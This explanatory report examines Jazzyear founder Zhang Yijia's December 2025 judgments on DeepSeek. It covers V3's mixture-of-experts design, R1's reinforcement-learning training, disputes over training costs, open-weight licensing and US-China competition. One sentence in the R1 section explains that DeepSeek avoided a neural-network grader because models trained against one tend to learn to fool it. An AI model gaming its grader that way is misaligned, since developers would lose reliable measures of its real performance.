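# Jazzyear and Zhang Yijia on DeepSeek and open-weight AI in 2025

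## Jazzyear, Zhang Yijia and the two DeepSeek models

Jazzyear (甲子光年, also transliterated as Jiazi Guangnian) is a Chinese company that publishes news and research about the technology industry and organises conferences for it. Zhang Yijia is its founder and chief executive. On 3 December 2025, at a Jazzyear conference in Beijing, Zhang presented thirty judgments on the artificial intelligence industry. In one of them, Zhang credited the Chinese developer DeepSeek with breaking the industry's habit of spending ever more on training.

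DeepSeek had become famous less than a year earlier with two models. DeepSeek-V3, released on 26 December 2024, is a general-purpose language model. DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, is a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and run them. DeepSeek reported that training V3 cost under $6 million, far less than people assumed a model of that quality needed.

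Jazzyear gives awards to companies in the sectors it covers and runs events for them, so it has a business reason to stay on good terms with Chinese AI firms and to find their progress impressive. Its judgments may still be right, but its praise is weaker evidence than the same praise from someone with nothing to sell to those companies.

### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer (幻方), a Chinese hedge fund that trades on mathematical models. High-Flyer had spent years stockpiling graphics processors and building supercomputers, which it called Fire-Flyer, to analyse financial data. In 2023 its head, Liang Wenfeng, decided to put the fund's resources into a company that would build its own advanced models, according to *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. (That article quotes a "Zhang" who praises DeepSeek for putting long-term technology ahead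 of quick profit. This is Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, not Jazzyear's founder.)

Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, reported that the fund named its new organisation DeepSeek in May 2023 and said it would work on "real human-level artificial intelligence". The plan included copying ChatGPT, but the larger part was research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

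By the time it released V3, DeepSeek already had a reputation in China as a research lab that undercut its rivals. Its previous model, V2, had set off a price war among Chinese providers in 2024. DW's *阿里云推出AI旗舰模型 称超越DeepSeek-V3* (2025) recounted this in a story about a new Alibaba model that the company said surpassed V3.

High-Flyer was funding DeepSeek in January 2025 and is usually described as its owner, but the company register does not list it as a shareholder. Exovera (2025) listed two shareholders: a limited partnership in Ningbo with 99% and Liang with 1%. DeepSeek's registered capital was just 10 million yuan, which is no guide to its spending, since High-Flyer's chips alone were worth many times that.

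The funding has also changed since then. *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (2026), a personal blog's annotated version of a transcript that Tencent Tech obtained, refers to a 2026 financing that reversed Liang's earlier stance against taking outside money, listing on the stock market and commercialising. A blog is a weak source for a corporate transaction, but this one is enough reason to include a date with any claim that High-Flyer was DeepSeek's only backer.

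### How V3 works

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, on each token (a word or part of a word), whereas a conventional ("dense") model uses all of its parameters on every token. Exovera describes V3 as "trained on 671 billion parameters", which is a common slip. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and that training set the values of the parameters.

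DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 explains the design. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through 61 layers. Each layer first mixes in information from the preceding tokens, a step known as attention. It then runs the result through a feed-forward network, which is where most of the parameters sit. In 58 of the 61 layers DeepSeek broke that second network up into 257 small ones, the experts. One of them, the shared expert, processes every token. For the other 256, this happens:

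1. A router compares the token's vector, $u$, with a learned vector $e_i$ for each expert and produces a score between 0 and 1, $s_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(u \cdot e_i)$.
2. It keeps the eight experts with the highest scores. The other 248 do nothing for this token.
3. It rescales the eight scores so that they add up to one. These become the weights $g_i$.
4. The layer adds the shared expert's output and the weighted outputs of the chosen eight to the vector it started with.

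In symbols, with $F$ for what an expert computes:

$$h = u + F_{\text{shared}}(u) + \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top 8}} g_i\,F_i(u)$$

The router chooses experts separately for each token in each layer. The term "expert" is slightly misleading, since nobody assigns the experts a subject. Any division of labour among them develops during training.

Designs like this have a known way of going wrong. If the router favours a few experts early on, those few get most of the practice, improve faster and attract still more tokens, while the others sit idle. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but the penalty pulls the model away from its real task of predicting text. DeepSeek mostly relied on something gentler. It gave each expert an adjustable bonus that counts when the router picks its eight and drops out when it sets their weights. After each training step the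 bonus goes down a notch for overworked experts and up a notch for idle ones. (DeepSeek did keep a very small penalty as well, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.)

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia made for China in response to US export controls. The H800 has slower links between chips, which makes it slower to send tokens to experts on other machines, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines.

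A dense model of 671 billion parameters would need roughly 18 times as much computation per token as V3. V3 does not save memory in a similar way, because the router might select any expert at any moment, so whoever runs the model has to keep all 671 billion parameters loaded.

### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, the version of V3 that had been trained to predict text but not yet to behave as an assistant. DeepSeek mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training adjusts it towards those that earn a reward. The company's January 2025 paper describes two attempts.

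The first produced the model R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave V3-Base problems with answers that a computer can check, such as math problems with a definite result or programming tasks with tests to pass. The model got one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. No human showed it how to reason. DeepSeek chose not to have a second neural network grade the reasoning, on the grounds that a model trained this way tends to learn to fool such a grader.

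The learning rule, group relative policy optimisation, is simple at its core. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and each answer's reward $r_i$ counts only in comparison with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose the model writes sixteen answers to a problem and four are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the token choices in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too much in one step. If all sixteen answers are right, or all sixteen are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore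 depends on a base model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time, which is why the quality of V3 mattered so much to R1.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single try at the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also grew much longer, although nobody had rewarded length. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages partway through.

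DeepSeek trained R1, its second attempt, in four stages. It first trained V3-Base on a few thousand examples of long, readable reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for staying in one language. Next, it had the resulting model generate many solutions and kept about 600,000 good ones. It added some 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other ordinary tasks, and trained V3-Base again on all of these. The last stage was another round of reinforcement learning, which covered general helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model publicly available at the time.

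Reinforcement learning alone produced R1-Zero. R1, the model that people downloaded, also depended substantially on worked examples, most of which came from DeepSeek's own earlier models. People often say that R1 was produced by reinforcement learning alone.

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. This was the largest one-day loss of value by any company in US stock market history. Xinmin Weekly (2025) put the loss at $592.7 billion, while Li (2025), in *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考*, put it at $589 billion. Shares in the chipmaker AMD fell by more than 6% that day, and Microsoft's fell by about 2%.

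### What Jazzyear published on DeepSeek

Jazzyear, a technology publication in Beijing, presumably commented on V3 and R1 when they were released, but searches for its articles, research reports and conference talks on DeepSeek from December 2024 to May 2025 found none, so its first reaction is unknown. The earliest document that clearly gives the company's view is the slides from the December 2025 conference, *2025人工智能产业30条判断* ("30 Judgments on the 2025 Artificial Intelligence Industry") (Zhang, 2025).

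This gap matters because other Chinese commentators quickly published views that are easy to mistake for Jazzyear's. The clearest case is Li Guojie, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. In an essay of early 2025, Li wrote that DeepSeek had broken a "superstition" that AI could only be developed with great computing power and heavy investment, and that Chinese technology companies had gone from following the rules to rewriting them. Xinmin Weekly published much the same opinion from Li on 24 February. Zhang made a similar point in a slide on training costs about nine months later. There's no sign that Zhang took it from Li, but the idea was not new by December 2025. Zhang also had most of a year's hindsight, so the judgment can't count as a forecast.

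### The December 2025 conference

Zhang's presentation had five parts. Zhang first reviewed the past year, then made a short statement about the present, and then defined "default AI", Zhang's term for AI that is present and switched on without the user choosing it or noticing it. The fourth part, by far the longest, contained the thirty judgments: eleven on technology, ten on products, five on industry and four on society. Zhang ended with the "intelligence curse", the worry that governments and companies will stop investing in people once AI can do their work.

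Only Zhang's name is on the title slide, but the credits at the end list a research team of three (Zhang, Song Tao and a colleague whose name is 努尔麦麦提·买合木提 in Chinese) and a separate video team. Zhang presented the judgments in public, but colleagues helped prepare them, and nothing shows who drafted which. The slides don't include guests' remarks. The news site 36Kr published a translated summary of the event, and where its wording differs from the slides, the slides are the better guide to what Zhang was claiming.

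The slides are headlines and charts, and a speaker may well have qualified aloud what looks blunt on screen. The review of the year has only a title slide, but the credits list a video team, so Jazzyear most likely showed a film. If the conference discussed the events of January 2025 at any length, it probably did so during that review.

DeepSeek plays a fairly minor part in the slides that exist. Under the first judgment, a chart comparing the capabilities of several developers' models over time includes ten DeepSeek models, among them V3 and R1. The later V3.2 is on a list of models under the second judgment, which is about the Transformer, the design that underlies nearly all current language models. DeepSeek has a substantial role only in judgment 07, on value for money, where Zhang credits it with breaking the industry's dependence on "throwing money" at training.

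Zhang gives no credit to R1's method, despite treating reinforcement learning as very important. In judgment 06, Zhang calls its combination with a general recipe a "key breakthrough", and in judgment 15 writes that progress in reinforcement learning has greatly improved AI agents' ability to cope with unfamiliar settings. DeepSeek appears on neither slide. The examples in judgment 15 are DQN and AlphaZero, two game-playing systems from Google DeepMind, and the technique of training models on human feedback. In the slides, at least, Zhang treats DeepSeek as important for its effect on costs. A researcher in the field would probably have considered R1's open demonstration of reinforcement learning at least as important.

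The slides also show Jazzyear's ties to the industry. At least nine of the thirty judgments come with a panel about a Chinese company or its product, and some of these read like advertising. In a heading for Judgment 25, on robots, Jazzyear announces that the company 它石智航 has released the world's first scalable dataset of its kind. Judgment 02 is that no rival has yet shaken the Transformer's position, but the panel next to it is about RockAI, a start-up that has replaced the Transformer with its own design. It's hard to see why that panel is there unless Jazzyear wanted to feature RockAI. It is not known whether any of these companies paid to be included.

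DeepSeek has no such panel, and its place in judgment 07 rests on a chart of training costs. The slide cites Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, and Artificial Analysis, which measures the performance and price of models. The claim about DeepSeek is easier to trust than most of the claims around it because anyone can check it against figures that Jazzyear did not produce.

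## What the training-cost figures measured and how Jazzyear read them

In judgment 07, Zhang argues that developers of large AI models have shifted from competing on scale to competing on efficiency, and that "cost per unit of intelligence" has become the industry's benchmark. Zhang supports this with three panels, which show training costs, running costs, and a list of recent techniques that save money.

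Zhang credits DeepSeek in the heading of the first panel, and adds there that the industry has begun to polarise. Zhang's chart includes Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, large American models that came out after V3, so Zhang evidently knew that some developers had kept spending. The claim seems to be that DeepSeek showed there was a cheaper approach and that only part of the industry adopted it.

Zhang's chart also treats V3 and R1 as different models, with a separate point for each, though it isn't clear what amount Zhang plotted for R1. People often quote V3's training cost as R1's, a mistake that Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek, computing, and a victory for open-source over closed-source* corrects.

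### The V3 and R1 sums

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives the cost in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). Training took 2.788 million of them on H800 chips, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

$$2{,}788{,}000 \times \$2 = \$5{,}576{,}000$$

DeepSeek gave no figure for R1 until September 2025, when it published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature*. The cost was $294,000, CTV News reported in *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The paper's supplement breaks this down into GPU-hours at the same $2 rate.

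| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: learning to predict text (pre-training) | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: learning to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: learning to act as an assistant (post-training) | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating worked examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
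| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

Pre-training made up about 96% of V3's training cost. DeepSeek ran it on 2,048 chips for roughly 54 days. It trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for a little over eight days.

The $294,000 covers only turning V3-Base into R1. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water on big tech’s massive AI spending* noted that it comes on top of about $6 million for the base model, but Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said the company had made the model for $300,000. Training R1 from scratch would take both runs, at a total cost of about $5.9 million. The more common mistake, giving R1 the cost of V3, is less serious because it understates the total by 5%, while the $294,000 figure understates it by 95%.

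The rate of $2 per GPU-hour is an assumption, since DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. V3 would have cost $8.4 million at $3 an hour and $4.2 million at $1.50. DeepSeek did measure the GPU-hours, but it is harder to judge whether its count is accurate.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* considered the suspicion that DeepSeek had misreported its costs and found it implausible. A rough check gives the same answer. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each of 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed

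$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, that works out at about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. An H800 can in theory do about 990 trillion at 16-bit precision and twice that at the cruder 8-bit precision DeepSeek used for much of the work. DeepSeek therefore needed 35% of the first limit or 17% of the second, which is nothing remarkable. Had it claimed a tenth as many GPU-hours, the chips would have had to run faster than their theoretical maximum. The check does rely on DeepSeek's word for one input. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but nobody outside the company can count the tokens.

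### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek's report on V3 says that the $5.576 million figure covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and trial runs on the model's architecture, algorithms and data. Geopolitechs cites this passage and calls the figure a fraction of what V3 really cost to train.

Trial runs can be expensive, because developers have to train many versions of a model to learn which changes help. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multi-head latent attention, which took a whole team several months to develop and greatly reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a conversation. The sum also excludes salaries, and Patel and colleagues report that DeepSeek allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million.

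A less obvious omission is the training of an early reasoning model. DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3 from "the DeepSeek-R1 series of models", according to a passage in the V3 report that Willison quotes in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*. This means it trained V3 partly on answers that the early model had written. DeepSeek must have trained that model first, but the 5,000 GPU-hours listed for V3's post-training look far too few to cover it, since R1-Zero alone took 101,000.

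Patel and colleagues thought that DeepSeek had also used outputs from OpenAI's models as training data, in which case OpenAI had paid for part of the work. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers said in documents released with the *Nature* paper that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' output.

Patel and colleagues also found it suspicious that the original R1 paper gave no figure for computation. They suggested that DeepSeek had omitted it because it would reveal more chips than the company's public statements implied. The *Nature* figures don't support this, at least for the final runs. R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3, on a quarter as many chips. DeepSeek's spending on failed attempts is still unknown.

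### The $1.6 billion estimate

In *DeepSeek Debates*, SemiAnalysis, an outside semiconductor research firm, estimated DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. It believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer and used for trading and research as well as for training and running models. SemiAnalysis was more confident in a lower figure, that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

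They also called the $6 million headline "wrong", and compared it to quoting one item on a parts list as the price of the whole product. That is a fair complaint about the headlines. But the $1.6 billion does not refute DeepSeek's number, and the two fit together quite well. Suppose the servers last four years and the $944 million covers the same period. The cost per chip per hour is then

$$\frac{\$1.6\text{ billion} + \$0.944\text{ billion}}{50{,}000 \times 35{,}040\text{ hours}} \approx \$1.45$$

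if the chips are always busy, and more if they sometimes sit idle. So SemiAnalysis's own estimate implies an hourly cost not far from DeepSeek's $2. V3's training run would have occupied all 50,000 chips for only about 56 hours. (This treats the chips as equally fast, which they aren't.)

The $5.576 million is the marginal cost of one more training run for a company that already has the recipe, the data and a working cluster. The $1.6 billion is a stock of capital, most of which is still there when the run ends. It roughly indicates what a company needs to find the recipe in the first place. An investor judging whether a start-up with $6 million could have produced V3 needs the second figure, which shows that it could not.

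Comparisons with American companies should also use the same kind of figure for both sides. Patel and colleagues put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, in the tens of millions of dollars. V3's $5.6 million should be compared with that figure, and DeepSeek's $1.6 billion with the billions that Anthropic raised from Google and Amazon. DeepSeek looks thrifty in both comparisons, but comparing the cost of its training run with a rival's whole budget makes the gap look hundreds of times larger than it was.

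### What users pay

Training is a one-off expense, while users pay by the token. The price per token depends on the cost of running the model, competition, and how much profit the company wants. Patel and colleagues believed in January 2025 that DeepSeek was selling access at cost to win market share. They pointed out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1.

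In March 2025, however, DeepSeek disclosed a theoretical "cost-profit ratio" of 545% on one day's traffic, which Sacra's *DeepSeek's cache-driven API advantage* takes as a sign of unusually high margins. At that ratio, each dollar spent on running the models would bring in $6.45. But DeepSeek calculated income as if it had billed every token at R1's price, although its chat app was free and V3 was cheaper to use. It also counted only the rental value of the chips as a cost, leaving out salaries and research. The real margin was certainly lower, but the disclosure still makes it hard to believe that DeepSeek was selling R1 at cost to customers who paid the full price.

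DeepSeek put the day's running costs at about $87,000 and its theoretical income at $562,000, a profit of $475,000. At that rate, it would earn back the $5.9 million for V3 and R1 in less than two weeks, but earning back $1.6 billion would take more than nine years. The cost of the final training runs therefore barely affects what a company must charge in the long run.

Zhang's slide does not clearly separate the cost of running a model from the price customers pay. The second panel is headed "inference cost" (inference means running a trained model), but its chart appears to show prices per million tokens. The third panel mixes the two. It includes DeepSeek-OCR, which saves computation by representing text as images and so needs 7 to 20 times fewer tokens. It also includes GLM-4.6, a Chinese model whose coding service costs a seventh as much as Claude, which could partly reflect a discount.

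### Testing "cost per unit of intelligence"

The phrase needs a unit, which Zhang's headline doesn't give. In practice, researchers pick a score on a test and track the lowest cost at which any model reaches it. If $c(s,t)$ is the lowest cost of reaching score $s$ in year $t$, the cost falls by a factor of $c(s,t)/c(s,t+1)$ over the following year.

Zhang's second panel gives three such rates. The cost of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell 9-fold a year. The cost of matching GPT-4 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell 40-fold a year, and the cost of matching GPT-4o on GPQA fell 900-fold a year. These rates differ so much that anyone who wants a dramatic number can get one by choosing which score to match.

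Later evidence supports Zhang on the general direction. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The estimate is a good reason to treat the measure as important, but neither it nor Zhang's own chart of running costs justifies crediting DeepSeek with the decline. The chart includes no DeepSeek models and nothing newer than December 2024, and prices were already falling fast before V3 came out.

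Zhang's claim about DeepSeek concerns training, where costs have fallen more slowly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that they fall about 3-fold a year and presents DeepSeek's techniques as an example of that trend, whereas Zhang sees them as a break with the past. Patel and colleagues agree with Epoch AI. They cite estimates of 4-fold a year, and of up to 10-fold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and argue that the world noticed this time because the laboratory was Chinese.

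A rough calculation suggests that both readings are partly right. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million to train (Patel and colleagues say only "tens of millions"). If training costs fell 3-fold a year, a comparable model should have cost about $17 million when V3 came out six months later. If they fell 10-fold a year, it should have cost about $9.5 million. V3 cost $5.6 million, so DeepSeek was ahead of the trend, but only by a factor of two or three. Most of the public astonishment came from comparing V3 with much larger sums.

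The weakest part of judgment 07 is the idea that the industry has moved on from piling up scale. The idea was popular in early 2025, when the commentator Guo Jin said in Xinmin Weekly's *AI大模型之战* (2025) that DeepSeek had turned a race for computing power into one of refining data and algorithms, and some analysts expected demand for chips and data centres to shrink. But by mid-February Nvidia's shares were back above their pre-crash level. Alphabet planned capital spending of $75 billion for 2025, up 42% from 2024, and Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year. In February 2026, two months after Zhang's talk, Alphabet told investors to expect capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for that year.

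A company's spending can rise while its unit costs fall if it buys enough additional units. If the unit cost falls 13-fold in a year and spending grows by 42%, the company is buying about 18 times as much. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues thought people were overusing the idea, but that it was closer to the truth than the fear of a glut, because DeepSeek's models had already pushed up the price of using H100 chips.

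## Open weights, US-China competition and China's path to AGI

DeepSeek's savings reached other companies largely because it published its models for anyone to run. Zhang's slides contain almost nothing about this, and none of the thirty headings mentions open source or open weights. No earlier Jazzyear page on the subject has been found either, so Jazzyear has no known view on the decision to publish.

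The pattern is visible in Zhang's own data, though. The capability chart under judgment 01 names 26 models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. All but one, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Max, are open-weight. Most of the American models on the chart are closed, and most of the open ones come from Meta. Zhang uses the chart to argue that AI keeps getting stronger and that competition grew fiercer in 2025.

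### What DeepSeek released and what it kept

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on China's open-weight developers, treats openness as a spectrum. DeepSeek is well towards the open end. It published the parameters of V3 and R1, code for running them, and unusually detailed papers, but withheld its training data and most of its training code.

That falls short of open source in the strict sense. A Chinese policy bulletin of April 2025, *开源大模型DeepSeek实现三个“首次”*, describes the standard that the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, adopted in October 2024. Developers must release the complete code for training and running the model, its parameters, and an account of where the training data came from and how they processed it. DeepSeek did not disclose which texts it trained V3 on. The bulletin nevertheless calls DeepSeek a new model for open-source AI worldwide, and Chinese commentators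 often use the term this loosely.

In practice, a company can run R1, modify it and sell products based on it, but can't rebuild it or check what it was trained on. Inspecting the weights can't settle the dispute over whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs.

The two models also came with different licences. DeepSeek released V3's code under the MIT licence, which lets people do nearly anything as long as they keep the copyright notice. It released V3's parameters under its own licence, which allowed commercial use but banned other uses, including military use, the exploitation of minors and fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. Anyone who distributed a modified V3 had to include the same bans. For R1, DeepSeek used the MIT licence for the parameters as well, and explicitly allowed people to use R1's answers to train other models. It also used the MIT licence for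 an updated V3 in March 2025. Wikipedia's *DeepSeek* describes the company's models as open-weight with some conditions on use, which fits the first V3 but not R1.

DeepSeek went further in February 2025, when it promised to publish five code repositories, as Silicon UK's *AI Start-Up DeepSeek To Open-Source AGI Code* reported. They were more modest than the headline suggests, containing software for using Nvidia chips more efficiently, such as a faster attention routine and a library for sending tokens to experts on other machines. This was probably more useful to a competing engineering team than another set of parameters, since it showed how DeepSeek had achieved its low costs.

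### Why give the weights away?

Liang explained the policy in July 2024, six months before R1, in an interview that ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translated. He mainly argued that secrecy doesn't protect a developer for long. In the version quoted in *What does the man behind DeepSeek want* (Sun, 2025), he said that "any moat created by closed source AI will be short-lived" and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they had learned. He also called publishing more a cultural act than a commercial one, because it earns a company respect and attracts talented people.

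R1 is decent evidence for the claim about secrecy. OpenAI hid o1's chain of reasoning from users and never published its training method, and DeepSeek matched o1 anyway. But this only shows that a developer loses little by publishing. The benefit has to come from reputation and recruitment, neither of which pays for chips. High-Flyer was paying for DeepSeek's chips, and DeepSeek had no plans to raise money at the time, according to ChinaTalk's introduction to the interview. With that funding, Liang could treat openness as a matter of culture.

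Another possible reason, which Liang did not give, is that a company short of chips can reach far more users if others run its model. In February 2025, DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments for access to its models because it lacked server capacity, while cloud companies in China and abroad were offering R1 on their own machines. This wider access may have been a lucky consequence of the policy rather than a motive for it.

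Liang apparently returned to the subject with investors in 2026. Gelonghui's *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文* reproduces a transcript, with a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. In the transcript, Liang says the founders were not thinking of getting rich or listing the company, and that DeepSeek still does not aim to maximise profit. Taking outside money has not ended the open releases so far. Sacra, a company-research site, still lists downloadable models among DeepSeek's products after the financing.

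### How rivals responded

DeepSeek had already forced its Chinese competitors to cut prices in 2024. When it offered V2 for 1 yuan per million tokens that May, Alibaba's cloud division cut some of its prices by as much as 97%, according to a Reuters story published by DW (2025). In 2025, competitors responded to DeepSeek by publishing their models' weights.

Baidu changed its position the most. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead of open ones, but on 30 June 2025 the company released its Ernie 4.5 models under a permissive licence. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2 in July, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) published those of GLM-4.5 later that month. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) attributes much of this to R1, which it says made open models easier to adopt and build on. In *The Future of the Global Open-Source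 AI Ecosystem* (2026), Hugging Face describes the same shift at Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing such models, so it has an interest in this account, but the release dates are broadly consistent with it.

DeepSeek made open weights the normal strategy for ambitious Chinese developers, but it did not introduce the idea. Alibaba had been publishing its Qwen models since 2023, and MiniMax released the weights of MiniMax-Text-01 five days before R1 came out. DeepSeek also relied on earlier open models when it made six smaller versions of R1 for people without large servers, building four on Qwen and two on Meta's Llama.

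In August 2025, the US company OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019, a decision The Information traced to DeepSeek's influence.

### The gap with the United States

In the headings, Zhang doesn't estimate how far Chinese developers are behind American ones, or say whether they are behind at all. Chinese and American models appear side by side in the charts. In judgment 22, Zhang argues that the top models are splitting into consumer and business products, with OpenAI and Anthropic as the two examples. Judgment 08, on alternatives to graphics processors, features only American companies (Google, SambaNova and Groq). Zhang expects such alternatives to grow from 30% of the market in early 2025 to half by 2029, and treats this as a change in chip design. Zhang doesn't mention export controls or Huawei in the heading, although these largely determine which chips a Chinese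 developer can get.

Wang Yu, a conference guest and professor of electronic engineering at Tsinghua University, addressed China's position more directly. According to 36Kr's summary, he said that China cannot simply expand scale and must optimise chips, systems and models together. This view should not be attributed to Jazzyear. Wang also helped to found Infinigence AI (无问芯穹), which sells software for running AI on mixed collections of chips, so he was recommending something close to his company's product. Infinigence has a promotional panel under Zhang's judgment 21.

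The advice is still sound. V3 is a good example, because DeepSeek designed it around the H800's slow links. The United States had restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China in October 2022, and a year later it blocked the H800 too. In August 2025, DeepSeek adopted a number format in V3.1 that it said suited the next generation of Chinese chips, which were not yet on sale.

Still, optimising everything together can't make up for a shortage of chips if competitors do it too, and Google has designed its own AI chips alongside its models for about a decade. In the 2024 interview, Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He said that weaker model design and training methods doubled the requirement, and that less efficient use of data doubled it again. He also said that DeepSeek's problem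 was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

Chinese observers disagreed about what R1 implied for the race. On 26 January 2025, the investment firm Shixiang held a closed-door discussion with dozens of researchers, investors and industry insiders. Schneider, Irene Zhang and colleagues (2025) identify the host in *DeepSeek*, and Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* translates the notes. Participants distinguished between explorers, who must train many models to find out what works, and followers, who can reach the same level with perhaps a tenth of the computing power because they know it is attainable. On this view, DeepSeek's costs were low partly because it was a follower, and a developer that wanted to lead would need many more chips.

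Li Guojie's essay on development paths, which appeared soon afterwards, was far more triumphant. Li also told Xinmin Weekly that DeepSeek's emergence was comparable to the release of ChatGPT. Li said it was the first time in the modern era that China had challenged Western dominance of a core technology through disruptive innovation rather than sheer scale. As chairman of Sugon, a Chinese maker of servers and supercomputers, Li then had a commercial interest in national self-reliance in computing.

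The Shixiang participants were more accurate about the frontier. R1 matched o1 about four months after OpenAI first showed o1, when OpenAI had already announced results for its successor, o3. A bilingual assessment that NetEase carried a year after R1 concluded that American models still led, especially in science and complex reasoning. It found that China's progress in 2025 had been uneven because export controls limited its access to computing power, but that it had done well at deploying models widely and cheaply. Experts interviewed by the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, for *DeepSeek一周年，中美AI之路再对比* (2026) were more optimistic, saying that the gap had narrowed during the year.

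By December 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese and trailed the best closed models by some months, about as long as R1 trailed o1. Chinese developers have done impressively to keep pace with a fast-moving frontier for almost two years under export controls, but they haven't overtaken it. Li's phrase about changing the rules fits open weights better than capability, because American companies did end up responding to a Chinese company on open weights.

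Open weights also complicate export controls. The US government can restrict chip sales, but not the copying of model weights that are already public. The policy researcher Dean Ball argued, as DW (2025) reported in January, that R1's small versions would spread powerful reasoning systems to local hardware, out of sight of any central regulator. Public weights help people who want to use a model, but they do much less for a Chinese developer trying to train the next one, who still needs the chips.

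### DeepSeek's money and chips in 2026

DeepSeek's 2026 financing suggests that Liang came to share the Shixiang participants' view of what leading would cost. In the company's first outside round, according to Sacra, Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. China's national AI fund, NetEase and JD.com also took part. Liang probably kept firm control, since he invested twice as much as Tencent, but DeepSeek now has the state and a direct competitor among its investors.

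A second round followed. On 5 November 2026, TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* put the money raised so far at 105.5 billion yuan, roughly $15 billion, with Tencent and CATL leading. TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, was passing on foreign press reports, so the exact sum is less certain than that the financing happened. Still, the reported sum is around nine times what SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had spent on servers by January 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that DeepSeek freed developers from spending heavily.

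DeepSeek is also moving from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had failed to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training, keeping Huawei's for inference. DeepSeek has since deployed its V4 model on Ascend, and on 30 September 2026 it published infrastructure software for those chips, including a compiler, a library for fast calculations and a library for communication between chips. Each component has a counterpart in the software DeepSeek had earlier published for Nvidia hardware, according to TMTPost's *deepseek为什么要在此时拥抱华为？*. Because the software is public, other Chinese developers can make the same move more cheaply.

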